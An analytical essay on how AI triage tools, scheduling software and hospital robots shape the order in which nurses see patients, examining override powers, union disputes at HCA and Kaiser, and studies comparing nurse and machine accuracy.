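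Some nurses lack the formal authority to challenge an AI system's predictions. Healthcare Brew's *Why nurses are protesting AI* (2024) cites a Wall Street Journal report that nurses at one Californian medical centre couldn't question a sepsis prediction without a doctor's approval. It also reports that 40% of respondents to a survey by the union National Nurses United said they couldn't override predictions about how patients would fare. The union campaigns against the way hospitals use AI, so the nurses who answered may not be typical.

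Managers can also keep the override but penalise nurses for using it. Pa Vue, a union representative at Kaiser, told The Markup that she had seen nurses get lower performance scores for going against the software based on their professional opinion. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports an August 2026 survey of 202 American nurses by Black Book Research. Only 38% felt safe overriding the AI, 57% had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions, and 52% had changed the sequence of care to meet clinical targets. The last figure is the most relevant here, because these nurses changed the order of their work even though no machine had taken the decision from them. Some of the changes may have been good, such as giving an antibiotic sooner. But a nurse who leaves a frightened patient to measure a blood pressure on time for the dashboard is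 following the target instead of her own judgment.

Removing staff changes the order in which a nurse sees patients less visibly. A nurse in Nevada told researchers that carers used to sit beside patients at risk of falling, until his hospital replaced those carers with one remote worker who watched several patients across five sites. If someone had been sitting with the woman in bed 7, she wouldn't have been competing with the patient in bed 3 for the nurse's attention. A remote worker can see her climbing out of bed and raise the alarm, but only the nurse on the ward can reach her.

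The last way advice can become a decision is when a system sorts requests before a nurse or doctor sees them. National Nurses United's *National Nurse magazine April-May-June 2024* (2024) quotes Kaiser's website on a system that categorises patients' messages and helps regional staff handle about a third of them, so those never reach doctors' inboxes. Kaiser presents this as relief for busy doctors, and for many messages it probably is. However, a doctor can't reconsider the rank of a message she doesn't know about.

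Even when a clinician reads every patient's file, the sorting may have shaped what is in it. In Romeo (2026), *Mental health workers say algorithmic triage is hurting patients*, staff at Rogers Behavioral Health, an American mental-health provider, say more patients have ended up in the wrong level of care since an AI chatbot began helping with intake. One former therapist noticed that patients did not seem to be screened for past aggression. Rogers says only licensed clinicians make admission and placement decisions, but the staff could still be right if those clinicians are relying on information that leaves out something they would have asked about.

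### The robot's next errand

Like the robot with two deliveries and one battery, any robot that chooses its own next task is also deciding the order in which patients get help. *Considerations for End-User Development in the Caregiving Domain* (Stegner, Porfirio and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a fictional scenario based on months of observation in an assisted living facility in the American Midwest. A caregiver has told a robot to refill all the residents' water every afternoon. During the round, one resident falls, and the caregiver has to go to her. Another resident is waiting for a shower and becomes agitated when people are late, so the caregiver asks the robot to tell him there will be a delay. The robot can finish refilling the water first or interrupt the round to deliver the message.

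In an invented example, a robot is delivering water to twenty rooms at two minutes each, and a message for an anxious resident arrives after the sixth. A first-come, first-served rule makes him wait 28 minutes. Interrupting the round gets the message to him in perhaps one minute and delays the remaining water by two or three. Stegner and colleagues think interrupting is likely to be the better choice here. But residents can give the robot tasks too, and if every request interrupted the round, those in the last rooms who never ask for anything might get no water. Treating everything as urgent would favour the people who call most often, and some of the residents who most need help can't call.

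One proposed scheduling method is for cases where a robot has more work than it can finish. The robot does some tasks only in part and drops others, but protects the critical ones. Someone therefore has to set a priority rule by telling the robot which tasks are critical. The dropped work resembles missed care in nursing, although a robot could at least list what it had dropped.

How people program the robot affects how easily they can overrule it. In another of their scenarios, the robot comes to empty a resident's bin while a second caregiver is using the bin to sort her mail, and the caregiver asks it to come back later. If the robot follows rules such as "if the bin is full, empty it", cancelling the task is simple, but postponing it may not be. A caregiver with full permission to change the robot's plan might then only be able to make it skip the room.

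In the four-bed example, suppose the nurse is at bed 7 and asks the robot to bring the portable monitor to bed 3, which takes three minutes, and the antibiotic to bed 9, which takes eight. Whichever the robot brings second will arrive after eleven minutes. The nurse will be free in a minute or two. If the robot has gone for the antibiotic first, she may well go to bed 12 instead of waiting for the monitor at bed 3. The robot's choice of errand will then have changed the order in which she sees her patients.

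A robot that does the shortest job first would bring the monitor early only if the monitor happened to be close, and would bring it later if it were further away. The same machine can therefore operate at two levels of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A committee might spend months examining the visiting order on its screen, which is level 4, and never discuss its choice of errands, which is level 7 or higher unless the robot asks first.

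### Rosters at HCA

HCA Healthcare, a large American hospital chain, draws up nurses' rosters with a program called Timpani, which forecasts staffing needs thirty days ahead from expected patient demand and staff preferences. The American Medical Association's *How HCA Healthcare uses scale to improve patient care* describes it as a tool that helps nurse leaders match staff to patients. HCA Healthcare's *Digital Exclusives* reports that it has saved those leaders hundreds of hours since its launch in 2023. They would probably save much less time if they checked every line of the program's roster as carefully as they once wrote their own, so at least part of the saving comes from accepting the program's choices without rechecking them.

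*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, examines Timpani from the nurses' side. It opens with Susan, a fictional composite nurse who can't find anyone able to override the scheduling system. The documented accounts come from eight focus groups with sixteen nurses in six states and a workshop with about sixty. According to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), participants described working six shifts in a row, having requests for days off ignored and, in one case, working a severely understaffed shift in intensive care. A psychiatric nurse in Missouri, whom the report calls Luke, said nobody at his site could change a published schedule. A team in Nashville controlled it, and staff could contact that team only through the app.

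HCA replied that nursing leaders at its hospitals can change or overrule schedules when patient care requires it. Both statements could be accurate, since leaders may rarely use this permission, Luke may not know about it, or hospitals may differ. HCA could settle much of this by publishing how often local leaders change a schedule, how long a change takes and how many requests fail.

The evidence on each side is thin. All the participants belong to National Nurses United, and Wells and Park acknowledge that they can't tell how common such experiences are. HCA objects that sixteen people with union ties aren't a reasonable measure of the tool. It says staff get 98% of their shift preferences across millions of shifts a year. At one preference per shift, 20,000 preferences in every million would still go unmet, so many nurses could be unhappy despite the high average.

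Nurses also describe effects on patients. WGCU's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026) quotes Amanda Hollingshead, an emergency nurse in Florida, who says that since Timpani arrived, her department has started shifts with fewer staff, had gaps at busy times and kept patients waiting longer for laboratory tests and medicines. Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), a second-hand summary of a Wired report, describes a critical care nurse whose four colleagues on recent shifts were all junior. She said she had to delay care for the sickest patients to guide her colleagues through milder cases. If her account is accurate, the roster led her to attend to milder cases first, even though it listed no patients.

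A union survey of 256 nurses who use Timpani also links it to understaffed shifts, according to WGCU. Palantir, the data company whose platform HCA used to build Timpani, has called the union's claims baseless and says its software gets patients into beds faster and prevents deaths. None of these accounts separates the program's effect on staffing from the effect of the budget. Wells and Park themselves blame understaffing on cost-cutting, and a human manager with the same money might have left shifts just as thin, although nurses would have known whom to argue with.

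### Mental-health triage at Kaiser

The dispute at Kaiser is about who decides what care people get when they first ask for mental health help. In a complaint to regulators, the National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW, 2026), which represents Kaiser therapists in Northern California, says licensed therapists used to spend ten to fifteen minutes on the phone with each new patient, asking about risk and listening to tone of voice. It says that since 2023, people who think they have anxiety or depression have been able to fill in an online questionnaire, called an e-visit, and receive a referral within seconds. Many who phone instead now speak to clerical staff, who usually take under three minutes and follow an algorithm.

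The complaint includes four runs through the questionnaire, which has eight questions on depression and seven on anxiety. Each question is scored from 0 to 3, so the highest possible scores are 24 for depression and 21 for anxiety.

| Depression score | Anxiety score | What the e-visit offered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Stress support, self-care apps or classes, with the local clinic as an alternative |
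| 7 | 7 | Virtual therapy with an outside company |
| 14 | 13 | Virtual therapy with the same company |
| 24 | 21 | Virtual therapy with another company, or therapy at Kaiser |

The person in the last row gave the worst possible answer to every question and, according to NUHW, got no indication of how soon an appointment would be. The e-visit leaves out the ninth question of the standard depression questionnaire, which is about thoughts of death or self-harm. Kaiser tells people with such thoughts on the opening page to phone their local clinic, so the patient has to make that part of the triage decision alone.

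Kaiser told Romeo that licensed clinicians make its triage and treatment decisions and that its technology supports their judgement. Its website says that a health professional reviews e-visit answers and replies within four hours. The union's timestamps are good evidence that nobody reviewed these four referrals before the patient saw them. The timestamps don't rule out a later review, and four runs can't establish how many people end up in the wrong place. Kaiser's statement might also be true in a narrower sense, if clinicians wrote the rule that links scores to referrals and the software then made each decision.

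If nobody reviews the referrals, the level of automation is different for the patient and the triage therapist. The patient sees a short list of options and can decline them all, which is about level 3. For a therapist who never hears about the patient, it is level 8 or higher.

Kaiser also has fewer of the therapists who used to do this work. Harimandir Khalsa, a triage clinician at one Kaiser centre, told Romeo that her team had shrunk from nine to three in just over three years. She said she had seen delays of weeks, and cases in which the new system missed self-harm or an earlier suicide attempt. Her account came during contract talks, and her union helps fund the outlet that first published it, as the article discloses. NUHW says a new triage therapist generally needs about a year to become fully competent, so with a smaller team Kaiser couldn't quickly return these decisions to people.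 California's Department of Managed Health Care is investigating the complaint, according to Piedmont Exedra.

### The NHS App

In England, the government plans to sort patients through a national app. In its 10 Year Health Plan, published in July 2025, it promised that the NHS App would give people instant advice on non-urgent problems and help them find the right service. Pkhakadze (2026), in *What Healthcare Professionals Need to Know*, says that introducing AI triage successfully will require a clear understanding of how the algorithm is validated, how it is tested for bias and what operational support exists. It is just as important that practices see the requests the app sends elsewhere. If the app directs a man with a cough to a pharmacy and his practice nurse never learns that he asked, she cannot move him up her list.

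## Clinical judgement compared with machine ranking

A nurse's power to overrule a machine helps patients most if she ranks them better than the machine does. She ranks them using clinical judgement, which is a professional's interpretation of a patient's condition and needs, and the choice of action that follows from it. In the invented night shift, the nurse uses it when she sees that the man in bed 12 is grey and quiet and concludes that he is in trouble. She uses it again if she goes to him before fetching the antibiotic for bed 9.

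A simple argument against letting machines rank patients is that they will do it worse than nurses, because good ranking depends on cues that people notice at the bedside and that aren't in the data. In *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement* (Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues, 2026), 38 intensive-care nurses in Istanbul reasoned in much this way about imagined situations with AI and robots. One said that the numbers on the monitor may be wrong, so she checks them first and then reassesses the patient. For example, a nurse at the bedside can see that a sensor has slipped off a finger, but a program may have only the bad reading.

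Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. A nurse may notice more than the machine and still rank patients worse because she misreads what she notices, is tired, or doesn't know that a patient takes insulin. The argument also needs the premise that the cues only she notices improve the ranking more than the machine's advantages do.

### What nurses notice before the numbers change

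Nurses often recognise that a patient is deteriorating through intuition rather than routine measurements, according to Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) in *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, a systematic review of what triggers that worry. They wanted to put the intuition into words, partly so that nurses could get medical help earlier. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* gives a change in pallor and small changes in mental state as examples of the subtle signs nurses notice.

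Such signs can come early. When a patient is losing blood, the vessels in his skin may narrow, which makes him pale and can keep his blood pressure nearly normal for a while. The nurse can also compare him with how he was earlier in the night, a comparison missing from a score based only on his present readings.

But measurements can give early warning too. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* notes that abnormal pulse, blood pressure, breathing, oxygen or consciousness can appear several hours before a cardiac arrest, an unplanned move to intensive care or death. In those cases, the patient needs someone to take the readings on time and act on them, and intuition may add little.

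Studying only patients who got worse also makes it easy to overrate nurses' worry, because it leaves out those who looked unwell but turned out to be fine. Anyone using worry to rank patients needs to know how many deteriorating patients it identifies and how many worries come to nothing, since time spent on a false alarm is time away from other patients. There is still good evidence that bedside cues add information to the vital signs, but it doesn't follow that worry should always come first.

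### Cues that reach the record

The premise that the cues aren't in the data is weaker, because CONCERN can detect some of them from nurses' charting. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center, it calculates a new risk score every hour from how often and when nurses assess each patient.

CONCERN gets this information late and second-hand, though. If the man in bed 12 goes quiet at 3:05, the nurse knows by 3:10, while an hourly score may not reflect it until 4:00. The score also depends on the nurse having looked at him. Sarah Rossetti, who led the work at Columbia, says CONCERN "would not work without the decisions and expert opinions of nurses' data inputs". A hospital that relied on the score to cut down on nurses' rounds would reduce the observations the score is based on.

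CONCERN is evidence that bedside cues can reach a machine, but it is poor evidence for replacing the people who notice them. It can pass one nurse's unease on to doctors and colleagues who haven't seen the patient. A robot with cameras might one day detect pallor or restlessness directly, but none of the studies discussed here tested that.

### How often triage nurses misjudge urgency

Whether nurses' extra cues outweigh their mistakes depends on how many mistakes they make, and the largest count comes from emergency triage. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in Northern California between 2016 and 2020. Five emergency doctors and three emergency nurses defined the correct rating based on the treatment each patient later received. For example, a level 3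 rating counted as undertriage if the patient later needed a critical intervention, such as a breathing machine, and as overtriage if the patient used fewer than two kinds of resource. A program then applied these definitions to every record.

By this measure, nurses misjudged 32.2% of visits, rating 28.9% too urgent and 3.3% not urgent enough. Among patients who needed the most critical kinds of treatment, nurses placed 65.9% in the top two levels and the rest in the middle of the queue or lower. Those placed lower included patients with strokes that required clot-dissolving drugs, at level 4, and patients with septic shock, at level 3.

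The figure of 32.2% probably makes nurses look worse than they are. Suppose a woman arrives with a sudden, terrible headache, and the nurse puts her at level 2, as the index requires for high-risk patients. If her brain scan is clear and she needs nothing else, she has used only one kind of resource, so the program records an overtriage even though the nurse followed the index. Sax and colleagues separately count the errors they call meaningful, such as a level 2 or 3 patient who needed no resources at all. Meaningful overtriage occurred in 7.0% of all visits and meaningful undertriage in 1.1%, together about one visit in twelve.

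The study's benchmark also misses much the same information as a ranking program, because it is built from electronic record data. The clinicians agreed with it in 96% of the 200 visits they checked by hand, and the disagreements involved things that are hard to record electronically, including pain and psychosocial problems. If a nurse moved a patient up the queue because he was in severe pain, her decision might well have counted as an error under this benchmark.

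A machine could probably help prevent some of the errors. Many level 3 patients counted as undertriaged because they later received an important emergency drug. In about half of these cases the drug was concentrated glucose, the treatment for dangerously low blood sugar. Over half of the people who got it were using insulin or a sulfonylurea, a diabetes tablet that can push blood sugar too low. A program can instantly look up a prescription that a confused patient might not mention in the few minutes a triage nurse has with them. Sax and colleagues suggest a flag on the nurse's screen for patients who use these diabetes drugs and for people who have recently been in intensive care.

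Error rates also differed by race, sex and age. Nurses undertriaged 4.0% of Black patients' visits and 3.1% of White patients' visits. After adjustment for vital signs, illnesses, neighbourhood and other factors, Black patients still had an 18.5% greater relative risk of undertriage, and Black men had a 41% greater risk than White women. Nurses undertriaged men more often than women and young adults more often than old people. Part of this may come from the standard used to judge triage, because doctors may not treat all groups alike either. Even so, these figures make it hard to assume that clinical judgement is safe and that only the machine needs testing.

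There is also no single standard of nursing to compare a machine with. Undertriage was three times as common at the worst of the 21 departments as at the best. The departments were also using an older version of the index, which its owners replaced in 2023 with one that includes more guidance on bias. Triage is the setting in which a nurse knows her patients least. The night nurse has watched her four patients for hours, so she may make fewer mistakes than a triage nurse, although by ten past three she may also be more tired. Sax and colleagues' figures can't show which of the two nurses makes more mistakes.

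### Testing machines against people

People often confuse results that answer different questions. A hospital that wants to replace a nurse's judgement with a program needs to compare the program with the nurse, while one that wants to give nurses the program as an aid needs to compare nurses who have it with nurses who don't. In either case, researchers may measure accuracy, meaning agreement with some standard, or what happens to patients. High accuracy doesn't guarantee better outcomes, because even a very accurate warning won't help a patient if no doctor is free to come.

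In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025) directly compared how well triage nurses and a program predicted which patients would need a hospital bed at six hospitals in the Mount Sinai system in New York. The study involved more than 500 nurses and covered nearly 50,000 visits over two months, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*. The program had learned from more than a million earlier visits.

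According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, the nurses were right 81.6% of the time and picked out 64.8% of the patients who needed a bed, while the program was right 85.4% of the time and picked out 70.8%. These percentages imply that about a fifth of the patients needed a bed.

| Of 1,000 patients | Nurses | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Needed a bed, correctly predicted | 127 | 139 |
| Needed a bed, missed | 69 | 57 |
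| Went home, correctly predicted | 689 | 715 |
| Went home, wrongly predicted to need a bed | 115 | 89 |

The program did modestly better than the nurses in every row. Combining the nurses' predictions with the program's didn't improve on the program's alone, which weakens the argument from bedside cues. If the nurses had been noticing important things that the program missed, the combination should have done better.

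However, needing a bed is different from needing to be seen first. A woman with a severe allergic reaction needs adrenaline within minutes but may sleep at home that night. A man with a broken hip will certainly be admitted, but he can usually wait longer. *Does Provider Identity at Triage Improve Machine Learning Prediction of Hospital Admission?* makes the same distinction, describing the Emergency Severity Index as a tool for prioritising care rather than for predicting where patients end up. The New York result is a good reason to let a program reserve beds, but it doesn't show whether bedside cues help in choosing between two waiting patients.

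### Language models at the triage desk

Research on language models comes closer to the question of who goes first, but the standard used to judge the models is often a problem. *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?* (Berthold, 2024) describes a study at the University of California, San Francisco, in which a model extracted symptoms from the clinical notes of 251,000 emergency visits. The article summarises the result as AI being as good as a physician at prioritising patients. The researchers compared the model's assessments with Emergency Severity Index levels, which nurses assign. A model scored against nurses' ratings cannot outscore the nurses, and a perfect score would mean it had reproduced their mistakes.

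Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, gave GPT-5-mini the notes of two children at a time and asked which child was more urgent. Across 228,104 visits it chose correctly 73% of the time, and it did better when the two children differed more. The nurse on the night shift has a similar task, but with four patients. To put the most urgent of four first by comparing pairs, the model has to get three comparisons right. If it independently had a 73% chance of getting each one right, it would get all three right about 39% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide. GPT-5-mini is also a small model, and larger ones might do better.

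In Thessaloniki, 25 emergency doctors triaged 39,375 patients as they arrived, and *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compares their ratings with those of seven language models. The best two, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 4, assigned the same triage level as the doctor in 61.7% of cases.

Percentage agreement can mean little, as Sax and colleagues' data show. Nurses in California put 61.4% of their patients at level 3, so a program that gave everyone level 3 would have agreed with them 61.4% of the time without putting any patient ahead of another. The mix of patients in Thessaloniki may have been different, so the percentages from the two places aren't directly comparable. A better measure is kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The level 3 program would score 0. The two best models in Thessaloniki scored about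 0.47 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, so they were sorting patients, though often not as the doctors did.

Kappa varies widely between studies. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* cites values from 0.125 to 0.899, across different models, sets of patients and ways of scoring. Someone could therefore cite a single value to argue that language models are nearly as good as people at triage, or that they are very bad at it.

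Invented cases tend to be tidier than real patients, and researchers choose the mix. Six language models reached 89.11% accuracy on fifty written urology cases in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*. Half the cases required immediate emergency care, so a program that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50%. The models usually recognised the emergencies but had more trouble deciding who could wait for a clinic and who could stay at home. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support*, used real triage conversations from Korea instead. The models still worked from finished conversations, so they did not have to decide what to ask next, which is a large part of triage.

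*Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic, 2026) compared how nurses, ChatGPT 4o and Grok 3 triaged children at an Istanbul hospital, using paediatric specialists' ratings as the gold standard. This is fairer to the machines than using the nurses' ratings as the answer key, because the nurses can be wrong too. But it still measures agreement with expert opinion. To find out who judged the danger correctly, researchers have to look at what happened to the children.

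The language-model studies give little evidence that a machine ranks patients better than a triage nurse, and they don't establish that the nurse ranks them better. Most test models that are at least a generation old, and most give the model text after a person has observed and questioned the patient.

### Giving the nurse a machine

Hospitals are more likely to buy a program as an aid than as a replacement, and there is evidence on aids from ordinary use. Andrew Taylor and colleagues studied an AI aid for triage nurses in three emergency departments of one American health system. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, a 2026 paper by Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, including Taylor, describes how the aid works and uses the earlier study's results to estimate its value to a hospital.

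After the nurse enters a patient's age, sex, way of arriving, vital signs, main complaint and medical problems, the program estimates three risks: death or intensive care, emergency surgery, and admission to hospital. If either of the first two is high enough, the program recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, the risk of admission determines whether it recommends level 3, 4 or 5. Within seconds the nurse sees the recommended level with a short explanation, and she can choose a different level. The program has no information about the patient's colour or manner, so only the nurse can correct for these bedside cues.

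Levin and colleagues compare the 180 days before each department introduced the program with the 180 days after. The share of patients whom nurses put at level 4 or 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, while the share at level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. Patients at levels 4 and 5 can often go to a fast-track area for quick treatment. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and the researchers attribute about 16 of those 19 minutes to the program after adjusting for other factors. If many patients at level 3 don't belong there, as Sax and colleagues' results suggest, the shift away from level 3 is desirable.

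A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. The departments had 9.6% more visits in the second period. Levin and colleagues think faster care made room for them, but more people with minor problems may have started coming, which would raise the share of low ratings even if nurses triaged as before. There were about 7,800 extra visits and about 12,400 extra low ratings, so even if every additional visitor had a minor problem, some 4,500 low ratings would remain unexplained. A real shift in triage is therefore likely, though a different mix of patients could explain part of the increase. Each department's 180 days before and 180 days after also fall in opposite halves of the year, although the staggered start dates should even this out somewhat.

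These results concern patient flow. A shorter stay is good for patients if the people whom nurses moved down the list could safely wait. Neither the length of stay nor the extra $15.4 million in revenue that Levin and colleagues report shows whether they could. Levin works for Danaher, the company that makes the program.

### A trial that counted deaths

In the CONCERN trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Rossetti and colleagues randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two American health systems to work with or without the score. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of patients died in hospital on the units with CONCERN, against 0.95% on the others. That is one fewer death for every 250 patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* reports that the trial covered 60,893 hospital stays over a year, and that patients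 had 11.2% shorter stays and a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis with CONCERN.

The reduction in the risk of death was 35.6%, but the two raw percentages give 42%. The lower figure presumably reflects an adjustment for any differences between patients on the two sets of units. Because the trial allocated 74 units rather than 60,000 individuals, chance could easily have left some imbalance. The trial is still much stronger evidence than a before-and-after study can provide.

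Some of the trial's results are hard to interpret. The rate of unexpected transfers to intensive care was 24.9% higher with CONCERN. CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* treats this as a sign that staff got help for patients in time. That is plausible, given that fewer patients died, but a fall in unexpected transfers would probably have looked like a success too. David Albers, one of the researchers, says he cares most about a 12% increase in people who left the hospital alive. More than 99% of patients survived in both groups, so this can't mean that 12% more survived. It may describe how quickly they went home.

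The trial offers evidence both for and against the argument from bedside cues. A program made good use of nurses' perceptions, which supports the idea that those perceptions matter. But they apparently did more good once a machine had collected them and shown them to the whole team. NEJM Journal Watch notes that warning systems based on physiological measurements have had mixed results, so the benefit may have come from using nurses' observations, or from the way staff responded to the score. The trial did not test the program against nurses, because both groups had nurses and the program can't run without them.

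*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports an even larger effect on deaths, but its result needs much more caution. The study randomly assigned 18,000 adults, in three equal groups, to an AI-supported triage system, the Emergency Severity Index or the Manchester Triage System, another scale for sorting arrivals. The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with AI than with the Manchester system (95% confidence interval 53% to 68%). With 6,000 patients in each group, an interval that narrow would require roughly 150 deaths in the AI group and 370 in the Manchester group. About 6% of the Manchester group would then have died before leaving the emergency department, several times the share of CONCERN's patients who died during a whole hospital stay. Either these patients were extraordinarily ill or something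 is wrong with the numbers. The study has a single author, and a hospital should wait for someone else to repeat it before relying on it.

Few other studies fill the gap. In *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage*, Kim, Nam and Lee (2025) looked for research from 2014 to 2024 on how AI triage affects workload, safety or decisions, and only eight studies met their criteria.

### Four beds, one nurse

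None of these studies tested ranking one nurse's patients mid-shift, as the invented robot does. The triage programs rate people as they arrive. CONCERN is used on the ward but, like NEWS2, rates each patient separately.

The closest example from ward work is CHARTwatch, a Canadian system that warns staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes an evaluation with 13,649 admissions to general medicine and 8,470 to comparison units. Charge nurses used the risk information when they assigned patients to nurses, so the system helped determine which patients shared a nurse. But the evaluation compared the whole package of alerts and responses with care before CHARTwatch and in the comparison units, so it can't separate the effect of better assignments from that of other changes, such as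 doctors arriving sooner.

Even less evidence supports the use of robots. The nurses in Istanbul discussed robots in written scenarios, and 82% of them rarely used AI for problems in intensive care, so their views are mostly expectations. The robot in Boston recommended labour-ward assignments rather than the order in which one nurse should see patients.

A hospital could test whether a nurse or the program is better at deciding which patients to see first. At random moments during a shift, a nurse would write down the order in which she planned to see her patients before looking at the program's list. Some weeks later, experienced nurses who knew what had happened to every patient, but not which list was the nurse's, would judge which order had been better. They would need to agree on a priority rule first, or they could disagree about the same two lists. They also couldn't see what would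 have happened if she had visited the patients in a different order, so the hospital would also want to compare harm on wards with and without the program.

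## Whether nurses catch a wrong recommendation

Even a program that ranks patients better than nurses on average will sometimes rank them badly. Most proposals therefore let the nurse override a recommendation by rejecting or changing it. Gombolay and colleagues, for example, favour a system whose suggestions a person accepts or modifies, which they place at levels 4 to 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. An override protects patients only if nurses can tell wrong recommendations from right ones. Researchers have tested this by deliberately giving nurses and doctors bad advice.

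*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, drawing on a 1997 analysis by Parasuraman and Riley, describes two errors that automation bias can cause. The nurse may do something because the machine wrongly recommended it, or fail to do something because the machine gave no warning. On a ranked list, these errors tend to occur together, because wrongly placing one patient first moves another down. If the list puts bed 9 first and the nurse goes there although the man in bed 12 looks grey, she makes both errors.

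Nurses can also make the opposite error and reject good advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found examples of both errors. It also describes clinicians whose trust collapsed after they saw a system make mistakes, even when it was performing as well as expected. A useful test has to count both errors, because a nurse can avoid either one by always rejecting or always accepting the recommendations.

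### Good and bad advice on a simulated labour ward

Earlier research suggested that people can trust robots too much. In a mock building fire staged by other researchers, every participant followed a guide robot, even when it led them along unsafe routes or seemed to malfunction. But most such experiments used novices, so Gombolay and colleagues wanted to know whether nurses and doctors would trust a robot as readily in their own work.

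Twenty-four nurses and doctors took part, seven more than in the version published in 2016. Each played the resource nurse in a simulation of the Boston labour ward in four ten-minute sessions. A small humanoid robot gave the advice in two sessions and a computer in the other two, with the same synthetic voice and on-screen text. The robot and the computer each gave good advice in one session and bad advice in the other, and nobody told the participants which was which. The participants had to accept or reject each suggestion about which nurse or room to assign to a patient.

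The good advice came from the program that had learned to imitate resource nurses. For the bad advice, the researchers made the same program recommend an action it ranked lowest.

| Source of the advice | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 188 of 208 (90.4%) | 26 of 204 (12.7%) |
| Computer | 176 of 203 (86.7%) | 21 of 214 (9.8%) |
| Both together | 364 of 411 (88.6%) | 47 of 418 (11.2%) |

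The paper mixes up its labels for the two kinds of error in places, so the raw counts are the most reliable figures. The differences between the robot and the computer are small enough to be due to chance. People clearly did not follow either one blindly.

However, some of the bad advice was easy to spot. The program chose at random between advice that was poor but possible, such as giving a new patient to a nurse who already had patients, and advice that nobody could carry out, such as putting a patient in an occupied room. Gombolay and colleagues don't give separate acceptance rates for the two kinds. If half the bad suggestions were impossible and the participants rejected all of those, they accepted about 22% of the bad advice they could have followed.

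The participants also answered quickly, about two seconds after the voice stopped, though they could start thinking while it was talking. That is enough time to notice that a room is full, but probably not to work out whether a patient is bleeding.

### After a run of good advice

People may accept more bad advice once they are used to a reliable machine. Some participants had two sessions of good advice followed by two of bad, and others had the reverse. With the computer, participants who had received only bad advice accepted 4 of 60 bad suggestions (6.7%) in their second session, while those who had just had two good sessions accepted 9 of 51 (17.6%) in their third. The difference was smaller with the robot, at 5 of 52 (9.6%) and 7 of 49 (14.3%). Gombolay and colleagues take this as a sign that a physical robot helps people adjust when the quality of advice changes.

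This evidence is weak. Each figure comes from only about six people. The researchers report the computer's increase as statistically significant, but they used a one-sided test, which can detect only an increase. A two-sided test, which they used for the overall error rates, gives a p-value of about 0.07, above their cut-off of 0.05. Their comparison also leaves out the first session, in which people accepted 9 of the robot's 51 bad suggestions, the same count as for the computer after good advice.

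With the robot and computer results combined, people who had moved from good to bad advice accepted 16% of the bad suggestions in the third session and 7.5% in the fourth. They seem to have become more careful, but every suggestion in those sessions was bad, which gave them plenty of warning. On a ward where one recommendation in twenty is wrong, the recommendation after an error will probably be right, and a nurse who catches the error may soon relax again.

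On questions about deception, suspicion and security, participants' ratings of the robot also changed less with the quality of its advice than their ratings of the computer did. Gombolay and colleagues see this as tolerance of the robot's errors and welcome it because it would help staff accept the robot. It could also be dangerous, since a nurse should become more suspicious of a robot that keeps giving her bad advice.

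### Three hours on the real ward

After the experiment, the researchers took the robot to a working labour ward, where three people used it over three hours. It read the handwritten whiteboard through a camera and answered spoken questions, such as where to move the patient in a certain room. In earlier checks, its vision system had correctly identified about 84% of handwritten names, so a person confirmed its readings during the pilot.

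The three users asked ten questions. Seven led to successful exchanges and three failed because of background noise, so the equipment could work on a ward at least some of the time. Gombolay and colleagues don't report whether the answers were good or whether anyone acted on them, so the pilot provides no evidence that staff would catch a wrong one. Two of the users suggested the robot might help to train nurses, where a wrong answer would do less immediate harm.

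### Fifty wrong recommendations in a thousand

Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and nurses respond as the participants did in the simulation. They would accept 11.2% of the wrong ones, or about 6, and reject 11.4% of the 950 good ones, or about 109. The table compares this with a program that makes only 5 mistakes.

| | 50 wrong in 1,000 | 5 wrong in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
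| Wrong, and rejected | 44 | 4 |
| Wrong, but accepted | 6 | 1 |
| Good, but rejected | 109 | 114 |
| Good, and accepted | 841 | 881 |

The nurses catch most of the first program's errors, but 109 of their 153 overrides, about 71%, reject good advice. These overrides do more good than harm only if following a wrong recommendation is more than about two and a half times as harmful as rejecting a good one. With the second program, it would have to be about 26 times as harmful.

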